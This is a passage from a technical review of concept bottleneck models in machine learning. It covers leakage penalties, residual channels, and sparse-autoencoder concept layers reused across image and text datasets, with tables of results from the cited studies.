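where z lists the values of the concept units. The first two terms reward accurate answers and accurate concepts. The third penalises any difference between a unit's distribution given the image and its distribution given only the true concept.

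For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 when the concept is true and −3 when it is false, and each unit has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the model encodes large and small round objects as 3.5 and 2.5. Each value then incurs a penalty of 0.125γ, and because of the noise, the head can tell them apart only about 69% of the time. The targets also give a person a definite value to enter when correcting a concept, unlike the unbounded scores of ordinary models.

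To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties off the concept list, then estimated how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the true concepts already did. On 3dshapes, the task was to name the shape, and the listed concepts were object hue and scale. On birds, the list covered 12 of 27 groups of attributes. All figures in the table are percentages.

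| Model | 3dshapes: wall and floor hue | 3dshapes: orientation | 3dshapes: task accuracy | Birds: unlisted attributes | Birds: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | 45.5 | 42.7 | 100 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
| Ordinary bottleneck | 18.1 | 20.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8 | 40.9 | 100 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Minimal, weak penalty | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
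| Minimal, medium penalty | 0.2 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Minimal, strong penalty | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.1 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

The penalty works well on 3dshapes, but the leakage figures in the weak-penalty row miss some information. The model in that row named every shape correctly, even though object hue and scale give almost no information about shape. Its concept layer must therefore still have contained the shape, although the leakage figures for the other properties are close to zero. With stronger penalties, accuracy fell to little better than guessing, as it should when the concepts do not determine the answer.

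The penalty removed less extra information on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest setting lowered the figure for unlisted attributes only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images. Weak and medium penalties still gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and birds when concepts were corrected. In an ordinary bottleneck, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error.

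*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* also applies a penalty to the concept layer, but with a different objective:

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

In this formula, Z is the layer before the concepts, C the concept layer, X the image and Y the label. The penalty covers everything the concept layer contains about the image, including the concepts themselves, whereas Almudévar and colleagues penalise only what remains once the true concept is known. The second term also rewards information about the label, whether it comes from the concept or from leakage. This objective therefore targets leakage less directly than theirs.

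Adding the penalty to an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck on birds nevertheless raised species accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7% and lowered oracle impurity from 4.7% to 2.0%. When the researchers removed the half of the concepts that best predicted the species, impurity was 16.3% without the penalty and 13.2% with it. Keeping the full concept list therefore reduced measured impurity far more than adding the penalty did.

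Two details make it doubtful that the improvement came from blocking leakage. First, a model that rounds its concepts and trains its two parts separately should not leak, yet it had an oracle impurity of 3.8%. The score must also reflect something else, such as errors in the concepts, and the penalty may have reduced that part. Second, the penalty is meant to reduce the information about the image in the bottleneck, but ordinary bottlenecks contained less of it than those trained with the penalty. The researchers suggest that ordinary bottlenecks discard too much useful information. That could explain their lower accuracy, but it does not show that the penalty worked as intended.

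### A residual channel for missing concepts

If the list of concepts is incomplete, a designer can add a residual, a set of unnamed variables that pass other information to the head. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (*Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, 2023) tested how much such models still rely on their concepts. They compared a strict bottleneck, a model with a plain residual, and one whose training penalises mutual information between the residual and the concepts.

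They measured accuracy with the model's own concept values, with the true ones, and with values from a different, randomly chosen image. They also replaced the residual with random values. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the concepts were 20 broad categories of five classes each, so perfect concepts alone allow only 20% accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Data | Model | Own concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
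|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Strict | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain residual | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Separated residual | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| Birds | Strict | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Birds | Plain residual | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Birds | Separated residual | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| Knee x-rays | Strict | 69 | 96 | 39 | – |
| Knee x-rays | Plain residual | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
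| Knee x-rays | Separated residual | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

With a plain residual, the bird model was almost as accurate with another bird's concepts as with those of the bird in the image, so its stated concepts explain little about its answers. Correcting the concepts to their true values still raised its accuracy from 79% to 93%, so testing only helpful corrections would not have revealed the problem. The mutual information penalty made the answers depend much more on the concepts, but lowered accuracy by three percentage points on birds and five on x-rays.

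Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, extend the comparison to celebrity faces and animals. They report that reducing the overlap restores reliance on concepts and robustness to intervention without reducing predictive performance. Judging by the earlier figures, this may not hold for every dataset.

Espinosa Zarlenga goes further, arguing that some leakage is desirable. With only 22 concepts for the bird photographs, a strict model identified 47.6% of species correctly, while a model with 500 extra unnamed units identified 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. The second model's training added a loss on its answers after every concept had been replaced with its true value.

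That loss also changed how the head used the concepts. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the residual model's five largest weights were also in the strict model's top five, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models from different random starts. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. A residual therefore does not have to displace the concepts from the largest weights, but this comparison does not measure how much the 500 extra units contribute together. Replacing the concepts with random ones would help to measure that.

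Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the residual supplies the label information that the concepts lack, and if each concept's own information stays in the part that a correction changes. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that corrections can still do arbitrarily large harm when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely. The head may have learned to combine a particular mistake in a concept with a particular residual value, so correcting only the concept gives it a combination it has not learned to handle. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the two conditions do not ensure useful corrections, which also depend on the head.

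Verghese and colleagues trained residual models on birds with lists of 50 concepts, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's additional training loss, correcting all 50 improved the answers on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding another training loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse, reduced this to 51.4% with almost no change in species accuracy. The increases were mostly small, and the average worst increase fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Correcting only a few concepts therefore still doesn't guarantee a better answer.

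Another approach updates the residual when a person corrects a concept. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat concepts and residual variables as jointly Gaussian and learn how they vary together. If a concept and a residual variable each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the expected residual by 1. They report better accuracy than competing models when the concept list is incomplete, and corrections remain effective. This addresses the mismatch that Verghese and colleagues describe, but the residual variables still have no names.

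### What a second task would require

None of these studies appears to have frozen a concept layer and trained a new head for a different task, so their evidence about reuse is indirect. The most relevant measurement is the orientation column for 3dshapes, because orientation was irrelevant to naming the shape. An ordinary bottleneck still removed about a fifth of the uncertainty about orientation. A new head for a task involving orientation could use that information, but its explanation would attribute the result to hue or scale.

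The ICL leakage score does not depend on the task label, so it stays the same when a frozen layer is reused for a new task on the same images. CTL must be recalculated for each new label, since a layer that scores zero on one task may leak on another. Intervention results apply only to the combination of layer and head that was tested. Retraining the head makes them out of date, and the new training must also include the extra losses that made corrections safer.

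A strict layer should be the easiest to reuse if its concept list covers the new task, because a new head has little besides the concepts to use. It fails when the task needs something not on the list, as in the 11% accuracy on CIFAR-100. A residual can supply missing information, but it learns only what helped on the first task and may lack what the second needs, so the owner would probably have to retrain it along with the head. The training method of Zabounidis and colleagues suits this kind of reuse because the task loss never changes the concept predictor, which could stay fixed while the residual and head are replaced.

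Parisini and colleagues recommend checking the concept list first by training several heads, from linear to more complex, on the true concept labels for the new task. If none is accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they conclude that the task is unsuitable for a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept a residual in that case, since a partial explanation is more useful with an accurate answer than with a poor one. That argument is convincing only if the answer depends substantially on the concepts, which the model's owner can test by swapping in another image's concept values. If accuracy barely changes, as with the plain residual on birds, the concepts do not explain the model's answers on the new task either.

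## Experiments that reuse one set of concepts across many datasets

None of the bottlenecks in the previous section had to work on a second task, partly because each one needed images annotated with its own list of concepts. Models trained on images and their captions remove much of the need for this annotation. CLIP, for example, represents images and phrases as vectors in the same space, so the phrase "striped" defines a direction along which researchers can score any image without first labelling examples of stripes. They can also define a direction with examples from another dataset, then use it to score images that nobody has annotated with that concept.

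### Post-hoc concept bottlenecks

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use both sources of concepts to turn a trained network into a bottleneck without retraining it:

1. They build a concept bank. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without it and use Kim and colleagues' method, described earlier, to find the direction c that represents it in the network's vectors. With CLIP, the vector of a phrase can replace this direction.
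2. They project the network's vector f(x) for an image x onto each direction, which gives the concept's score:

$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

3. They train a sparse linear head on the scores.
4. If the concepts are not enough for the task, they freeze everything so far and train a second linear predictor on f(x) itself, adding its output to the head's. This is an optional residual of the kind described in the previous section.

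The table shows accuracy for the two CIFAR datasets and AUC for two skin-image datasets, where the task is to tell malignant from benign lesions.

| Dataset | Source of the concepts | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Labelled images from another dataset | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Phrases | 88.8% | 83.3% | 87.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labelled images from another dataset | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
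| CIFAR-100 | Phrases | 70.1% | 60.0% | 69.1% |
| HAM10000 (skin) | Labelled images from another dataset | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC (skin) | Labelled images from another dataset | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The borrowed bank for CIFAR-100 has 170 general concepts, such as objects, textures and settings, and using it lowers accuracy by 18 percentage points. Phrases do better, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues chose them for this task by looking up each class name in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts (e.g. cats have whiskers). So part of the gain may come from concepts that fit the classes better.

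The skin images are a harder test of reusing concepts across datasets. The network was trained on HAM10000, but the eight concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", came from a third dataset. On HAM10000, the eight concepts nearly matched the full network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a near match on ISIC too, but AUC fell by 0.085 there, a substantial loss. The concept weights in the HAM10000 head agree with medical knowledge; for instance, a veil counts towards a diagnosis of malignancy. These AUC results don't establish that the "veil" score still identifies veils in the new images, because AUC only measures how well the model diagnoses.

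They also tested control on shifted data by editing the head instead of correcting single images. In one of ten scenarios, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but the test photographs of tables did not. Setting the weight of "dog" to zero for the class "table", and making the corresponding edit in the other scenarios, raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. Scaling up the remaining weights to compensate raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images like the test images reached 85.9%, so the edit achieved almost half of the gain from fine-tuning without any new data. With a residual, the edit was less effective (65.7% to 71.3%), probably because the residual still contained information about the dog.

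In a second experiment, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers chose which concepts to delete. They saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class, but not the model's accuracy or the fault in the training data. They took 34 seconds per scenario on average, and accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%. All 30 participants improved the model on average, though only eight improved it in all nine scenarios. This is good evidence that people can use concept names to repair a model after the images change. The classes stayed the same, so the experiment does not test the names on a new task.

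### Concept lists written for a task or changed afterwards

Many later bottlenecks get their concepts from a language model. *Explain via Any Concept* (Tan, Zhou and Chen, 2024) describes two of the best known. The label-free CBM uses a language model to generate concepts relevant to the classes, then trains a concept layer with CLIP's similarity scores instead of human labels. LaBo keeps CLIP frozen and learns only the weights from concepts to classes, but it can need 10,000 concepts for 200 classes. Neither method needs concept annotation, but both generate a new list for each dataset, so they do not reuse concepts.

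Tan and colleagues' own model, OpenCBM, keeps the task fixed and lets the user change the concepts after training. They train an image network for the task while pulling each image's vector towards the average CLIP vector for its class. This brings the network into the space CLIP uses for phrases. The trained head has a weight vector v for each class c, which they rewrite in terms of whatever phrases the user supplies:

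$$v_c = \sum_i \alpha_{ci}\, t_i + R_c$$

Here t is the CLIP vector of a phrase, α is the phrase's importance for the class, and R is the part of the head that the phrases cannot express. If R is large, an algorithm searches a bigger vocabulary for the phrase closest to R, adds it, and repeats. A user can subtract the direction for "sky" from every class to see how much the model's accuracy depended on it, even though nobody trained the model to predict sky. Tan and colleagues report accuracy 9% above the previous best bottleneck on the bird photographs.

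A small R is weak evidence that the phrases explain the class, because R can always be zero when there are as many independent phrases as dimensions, whatever the phrases mean. Random directions did well in Srivastava and colleagues' analysis for the same reason. The training method also gives all images of a species the same target, so it does little to make the network distinguish a bird with raised wings from one of the same species with folded wings. OpenCBM can use many vocabularies for one task, but a new task requires training the image network again, so it does not provide a single vocabulary that works across tasks.

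### One frozen concept layer for four datasets

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, test reuse most directly, because they fix the concepts before choosing a task. They train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on CLIP's vectors for CC3M, a large general collection of images. For an image vector a, the SAE computes feature values z and a reconstruction â:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E^{\top} a), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^{\top} z$$

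ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero on any one image. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the SAE turns 1,024 numbers into 8,192 features.

Each feature has a dictionary vector p, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Rao and colleagues name each feature after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to p, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. They then freeze the SAE and train only a linear head for each of four datasets, with a penalty on the head's weights. ImageNet covers 1,000 kinds of object and Places365 covers 365 kinds of scene. The table gives accuracy in percent with the larger ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

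| Model | Concepts chosen for the task | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head on CLIP's own vectors | – | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| Discover-then-Name | no | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| LaBo | yes | 78.9 | – | 95.7 | 81.2 |
| Label-free CBM | yes | 75.4 | 50.6 | 94.6 | 77.4 |

The shared layer is at most one percentage point less accurate than the unrestricted head, and it is more accurate than both methods that choose concepts for each task. Rao and colleagues selected the SAE's settings by performance on ImageNet, so that dataset was not entirely new. But choosing a different SAE for each dataset did not improve accuracy with ViT-B/16, and improved it by at most 1.7 points with ResNet-50.

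This is strong evidence on the accuracy test and almost none on the meaning test. As with the mixed features earlier, if the reconstruction is close, any linear head w on CLIP's vectors has a near equivalent on the SAE's features, which gives each feature the weight w · p. High accuracy therefore confirms that the dictionary preserved CLIP's information, but shuffling the features' names would not change the accuracy.

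To check the names, Rao and colleagues surveyed 22 people at their institution. The survey covered 15 SAE features and nine of CLIP's original dimensions, which another method had named. For each one, people saw twelve images that activated it most strongly, four each from ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M. They rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name described it.

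In the survey, SAE features scored much higher than CLIP's own dimensions on consistency, and their names were generally more accurate. But scores fell as features matched their closest word less well. The five features from the worst-matched 2,000 scored poorly, which suggests that many of the 8,192 features have no clear meaning for a person. Because the images came from several datasets, the survey gives some evidence about whether meaning carries over between them, but it used only the strongest activations, while a task head also uses weaker ones.

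A single word can also be too coarse. Two features were both named for bridges, although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those two phrases to the vocabulary gave the features different names. Removing the word "bridge" instead produced names such as "prague" and "lisbon", so a feature's name depends partly on the words available.

The researchers tested control on a fifth dataset, Waterbirds. In its training images, every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test images mix birds and backgrounds. They trained a head with five concepts per class and sorted the ten concepts by name into bird concepts ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks") and others, including "forest" and "beach". They then removed one group or the other. The table gives accuracy in percent.

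| Test images | All ten concepts | Bird concepts only | Other concepts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82.8 | 89.4 | 60.8 |
| Landbirds on land | 98.6 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 71.3 | 86.6 | 28.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.3 | 91.4 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on land | 57.5 | 71.3 | 28.8 |

The names were accurate enough for the researchers to choose which concepts to remove, and removing them helped most where the background was misleading. This is the study's best evidence that the frozen concepts kept their meaning on a new task. But even with only bird concepts, the model was 20 points less accurate for waterbirds on land than on water. The "gull" and "ducks" concepts may still respond partly to water, or the birds may be harder to recognise without it. Rao and colleagues give a similar example in which the "plane" feature responds to a picture of an airport terminal.

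They also found few detailed concepts, such as the parts of a bird's body, which limits the tasks the layer can serve. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compared several bottlenecks on the bird photographs using the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Discover-then-Name identified 68.4% of the species, while an unrestricted linear head identified 72.1%.

### Captions and segmentation

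Nearly all the new tasks in these studies are additional classification datasets, and most of the heads are linear. These tasks differ in the subject of their images but require the same kind of output. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of task, using one concept layer for classification, segmentation (labelling each region of an image) and captioning.

Their SAE takes a vector for each small patch of the image, after a step that makes the vectors of similar patches more alike. It has 8,192 concepts, and about twelve are active per patch. Training requires the first few concepts to reconstruct the vector reasonably well on their own, so they tend to be general, and later ones add detail. If a general concept is almost always active whenever a specific one is, the method treats the general concept as the parent. It then names the specific concept from the sum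 of both concepts' dictionary vectors, because the specific concept's vector alone may contain only what distinguishes, say, a sailboat from other boats.

Accuracy was 78.9% on ImageNet and 55.4% on Places365, close to the figures for Discover-then-Name. For segmentation, Wittenmayer and colleagues rebuild each patch's CLIP vector from its concepts and label the patch with the closest word. The average score for overlap with the correct regions was 41.3 out of 100 over eight benchmarks, compared with 41.4 for the same method without concepts. The earlier argument about linear heads also applies here, because the closest word should rarely change if the reconstruction is accurate.

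In a larger change of task, the researchers used the concepts for captioning. They trained a small network to pass the concept values to a language model, and fine-tuned both to write captions. The captions were about as good as those from the original vectors. In one example, removing the "cake" concept took the cake out of the caption and left the drink, and removing "drink" did the reverse. Editing concepts therefore controlled the output on a task other than classification, but the evidence is only a few examples. Interpretability also stops at the concept layer, because a reader cannot trace how the language model turns concepts into words.

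Wittenmayer and colleagues asked five people to rate each of about 1,000 concepts. More than half were rated mostly or completely consistent. The survey was far larger than the one for Discover-then-Name, but it also relied on the most strongly activating images.

### A broad vocabulary or a short explanation

A vocabulary that serves many tasks has to be large, which makes it harder to interpret. When Wittenmayer and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 16,000 concepts, accuracy rose slightly, from 78.2% to 78.6% on ImageNet and from 55.5% to 56.0% on Places365. But an automatic measure of how consistent each concept's evidence is across images fell from 0.488 to 0.418. Large dictionaries can also contain several near-copies of one concept, which makes that concept harder to remove by hand.

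A sparse head shortens the explanation without changing the vocabulary. Rao and colleagues counted how many concepts account for 90% of the winning class's score and found that models with very few concepts per decision lost little accuracy. Users still see a different handful of concepts for each image, drawn from thousands.

Another option is to select a small vocabulary for each task. Gong and colleagues start with an SAE on CLIP's vectors, then prompt multimodal models to describe the images that most activate each feature and discard descriptions of things that are not visible or not relevant to the classes. From the remaining phrases, they pick the ones that best reconstruct the image vectors. Average accuracy on eleven datasets, ranging from aircraft to satellite images, was 86.97%, compared with 87.38% for an unrestricted linear head. In tests on three of the datasets, accuracy levelled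 off at around 300 concepts, and 50 gave reasonable results.

In a survey of 39 volunteers, explanations from this method received higher ratings than those based on a language model's general knowledge of the classes. The phrases can still mislead. One of the top three concepts for a correctly classified Tibetan terrier was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The method chooses concept values that rebuild the image's vector, which does not guarantee that every phrase is true of the image. The method also selects new concepts for every dataset, so its eleven results are evidence that the procedure transfers, but not that the concepts do.

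Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, make the strongest case for small vocabularies, arguing that a model should keep only the concepts that a task and an image need. Their method, AnyBottle, starts from a general SAE and a "teacher", an ordinary network trained on the same image vectors without concepts. It adds concepts one at a time:

1. It fits the concepts selected so far to the teacher's outputs and computes what they leave unexplained, R.
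2. It takes the images with the largest unexplained part and finds regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current concept model.
3. Among the SAE features active in those regions, it adds the one that best matches R. With c as the list of a feature's values over all images, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

Selection ends when accuracy is close to the teacher's or stops improving. The final head trains on randomly shortened versions of the list of selected concepts, always keeping those chosen first, so it works with any number of concepts from the start of the list and can stop early on an easy image.

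| Dataset | Classes | Concepts selected | Accuracy compared with the teacher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette (varied objects) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 |
| Dogs-10 | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Mixed-20 (animals and machines) | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines-15 | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers-102 | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| ISIC-7 (skin) | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

Two concepts were enough for 90% confidence on one photograph of a gorilla, while a difficult picture of a polar bear needed 14 for 95%. The skin images needed the most concepts despite having the fewest classes, which Stammer and colleagues attribute to a difficult task and a weak teacher. A general dictionary may also describe skin lesions poorly, so that it takes many loosely related features to replace a few medical ones.

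Small vocabularies make it practical to check the concepts' names. The six tasks together need at most 870 of the dictionary's 8,192 concepts. Stammer and colleagues propose having an automated agent test each concept on edited images and a person then review the result, which would be impractical for thousands of features.

But AnyBottle gives up part of this reuse. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned the SAE for each task so that the teacher would give similar answers on the reconstructed vectors. A feature checked on dogs may therefore have changed when it is used for the machine task, and its name would need checking again. Fine-tuning helped most on the flowers and skin images, where the general dictionary fitted worst. An owner with a few unusual tasks may do better with a small vocabulary for each, while one with dozens of tasks on everyday photographs may save work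 by checking a frozen dictionary once and using sparse heads.

AnyBottle also selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, whether or not the teacher relies on relevant features. If the teacher identifies waterbirds by the water in the background, the bottleneck will tend to do so too, though its shorter list of concepts should make this easier to notice.

### Sparse autoencoder features in language models

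Researchers also train SAEs on the internal activity of language models, again without choosing a task. If the features correspond to separate concepts, a new classification task should need only a few of them. The theory of sparse heads then predicts an advantage for classifiers that use these features when labelled examples are scarce.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B, an open model from 2024. For each task, they selected the SAE features whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a sparse linear head on them. They compared this with probes, which are predictors trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probes included ordinary logistic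 regression, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and small neural networks.

The researchers imitated the choice a practitioner would face. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE heads among the options and once without, and compared the results on test data. With plenty of training examples, they picked an SAE head in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE heads slightly lowered average test performance. They again found no average benefit when they reduced the training set to as few as two examples and made one class rare. When they flipped some of the training labels, the SAE heads did no better than logistic regression.

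SAE heads also often did worse than logistic regression when the texts changed. In a task that required detecting the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature tracked an English expression, not the broader concept, so the label "mentions of living rooms" would have been accurate only on the original texts.

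An earlier report that SAE features beat probes seems to have depended on comparing them with weak alternatives. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's largest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last word. SAE heads then beat probes limited to the last word on 19.6% of tasks. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the probes could also combine information from the whole text.

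The features did have practical uses. The researchers used one to find wrong labels in a grammar dataset, and another to find that the AI-written texts in a collection tended to end with a full stop while the human ones ended with a space. They found the same things with ordinary probes, though the tools for describing features already existed for the SAE. The study is strong evidence against an accuracy advantage for these SAEs, but it does not compare how easily people understand the two kinds of predictor.

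One possible explanation is that current SAEs do not recover the concepts well enough. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests them on artificial activations built from known features. Probes trained on those features reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Unlike in real language models, the true features are known, so the gap can be attributed to the SAEs rather than to noisy labels.

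*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that both methods, including ordinary probes, can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, suppose three concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The training texts contain either concepts 1 and 2 or concepts 2 and 3, always at equal strength. If a probe for concept 1 puts its boundary midway between these two cases, a text with concepts 1 and 3 falls exactly on the boundary, so the probe can detect concept 1 there no better than chance.

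The paper proposes sparse coding as a remedy. For each input, sparse coding runs a separate search for the few directions that best add up to the input's activity. In this example, concepts 1 and 3 are the only pair that can produce the new point in positive amounts, so the search finds the right answer. An SAE uses a fixed encoder instead of a search, and in the paper's own example it failed to recover the concepts, while sparse coding recovered them up to scale. Sparse coding depends on knowing or learning the directions. Nobody knows how many concepts real language models have, so the paper could test only whether the search remains practical and useful for them.

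Some reuse is possible even between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved sparse heads from a small Pythia language model to a larger one. Without retraining, the heads worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those about programming languages and human languages. Retraining the heads on the same features restored performance in those cases, so the transferred features still contained the necessary information and only the heads' weights had to change.

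### Concept bottlenecks for text

An SAE probe becomes a concept bottleneck when a language model's answer has to pass through a limited set of named features. Stammer and colleagues describe two earlier designs. One, from 2023, uses a language model to generate new concepts from texts that the bottleneck misclassified. The other, from 2025, ranks automatically discovered concepts by importance and adds them until they stop helping.

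For text, AnyBottle uses Gemma in place of the image network, along with an SAE for Gemma. On AG News, a dataset for classifying news stories by topic, about 94 concepts gave 90.4% accuracy, the same as a linear head on 31,477 features. On PubMed-20k, a dataset for classifying sentences in medical abstracts by their role, 100 concepts gave 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for 25,893 features.

The concepts in the smaller sets were also easier to describe. One language model wrote a description of each concept from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict the concept's activity on new texts. On AG News, the correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged 0.47 for the selected concepts and 0.33 for the full set. Even a correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a person who relies on the descriptions will often misjudge when a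 concept is active.

AnyBottle's results depended heavily on the teacher. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the trained teacher with one that takes its answer directly from a language model's next-word predictions, AnyBottle chose 30 concepts for AG News and reached only 70.5%. A linear head on all the active features of the same dictionary reached 88.3%. The dictionary contained the information, but nothing in the method favored concepts that the weak teacher did not use.

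## Tests of whether reused concepts keep their meaning

The survey by Rao and colleagues gave only limited evidence that concept names keep their meaning across datasets. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse more directly, by examining whether a unit that learned "striped" from one set of images still responds to stripes in another.

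### "Striped" on a new dataset

The researchers used Elements, a synthetic image set whose objects have a known shape, colour and texture. The task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes determined by the true concepts. The researchers took a frozen image network trained on pictures with several objects and learned a direction for each concept in its representations. They learned these directions either from the task's own images or from other images with correct labels, such as abstract striped patterns.

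They then gave each concept layer two heads. One was trained on the layer's values in the usual way, and the other applied a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concept values are right. Unlike the trained head, the fixed rule cannot adapt to units that do not match their names. The table gives percentages, and its last four rows cover layers trained on faulty labels for the task's own images.

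| Source of the concept labels | Agreement with those labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Answers, trained head | Answers, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, abstract patterns | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 75 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 79 | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 85 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 74 | 85 | 100 | 4 |

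The layer that learned from abstract patterns recognised the concepts almost perfectly in those patterns but much less well in the task images. Its trained head still got every answer right, so task accuracy alone would not have revealed the weaker concept recognition. With the fixed rule, accuracy fell to 21%.

A milder fault appeared in a layer that learned from images with several objects. Its directions were almost the same as those learned from the task images (a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical), and the fixed rule reached 99%, but concept accuracy was only 70%. The directions had probably kept their meaning while the right cut-off between "striped" and "not striped" had moved. A few labelled images from the new dataset should reset the cut-off, but they cannot repair a direction that tracks something other than the concept.

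Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that requires no concept labels on the new dataset. They train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of images apart from the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, the estimated distance between the sets is

$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Half of this distance appears in an upper bound on the concept error for the new images. On Elements, the distance correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy at above 0.9. The researchers also moved concepts between bird photographs and Broden, a general collection of images with concept labels, for example by matching "bill" to "beak". The correlation there was above 0.85, but they had only two image sets to compare.

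The distance is more useful for choosing between sources of concepts than for guaranteeing that one will work. At a distance of 2, the bound allows any error. The classifier may also separate the sets by their backgrounds, which should not affect a good "striped" unit. The bound is informative only if the concept has the same definition in both datasets, so it would not detect that two groups of annotators disagreed about what counts as striped.

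### Labels from vision-language models

Having another AI model label the concepts in the task's own images avoids the change of dataset. The random errors in the table did little damage. If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, a predictor that fits them gives a striped object a 75% chance of being striped, which is still above 50%. Systematic errors are worse, because a labeller that marks "boat" whenever an image contains water will produce a "boat" unit that responds to water.

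Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that, for a linear concept predictor, faulty labels lead to the same result as true ones if the errors are uncorrelated with the network's activations. They suggest comparing labellers by their average correlation, which was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches for phrases, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for the image model DINOv3. Grounding DINO ranks first because its correlation is lowest, yet the fixed rule reached only 4% with its labels. The correlation ignores the size of the errors, and Grounding DINO missed many of the concepts in these geometric images. Its concept accuracy was still 85% because any one object lacks most of the concepts, so a unit whose output is always low is usually right.

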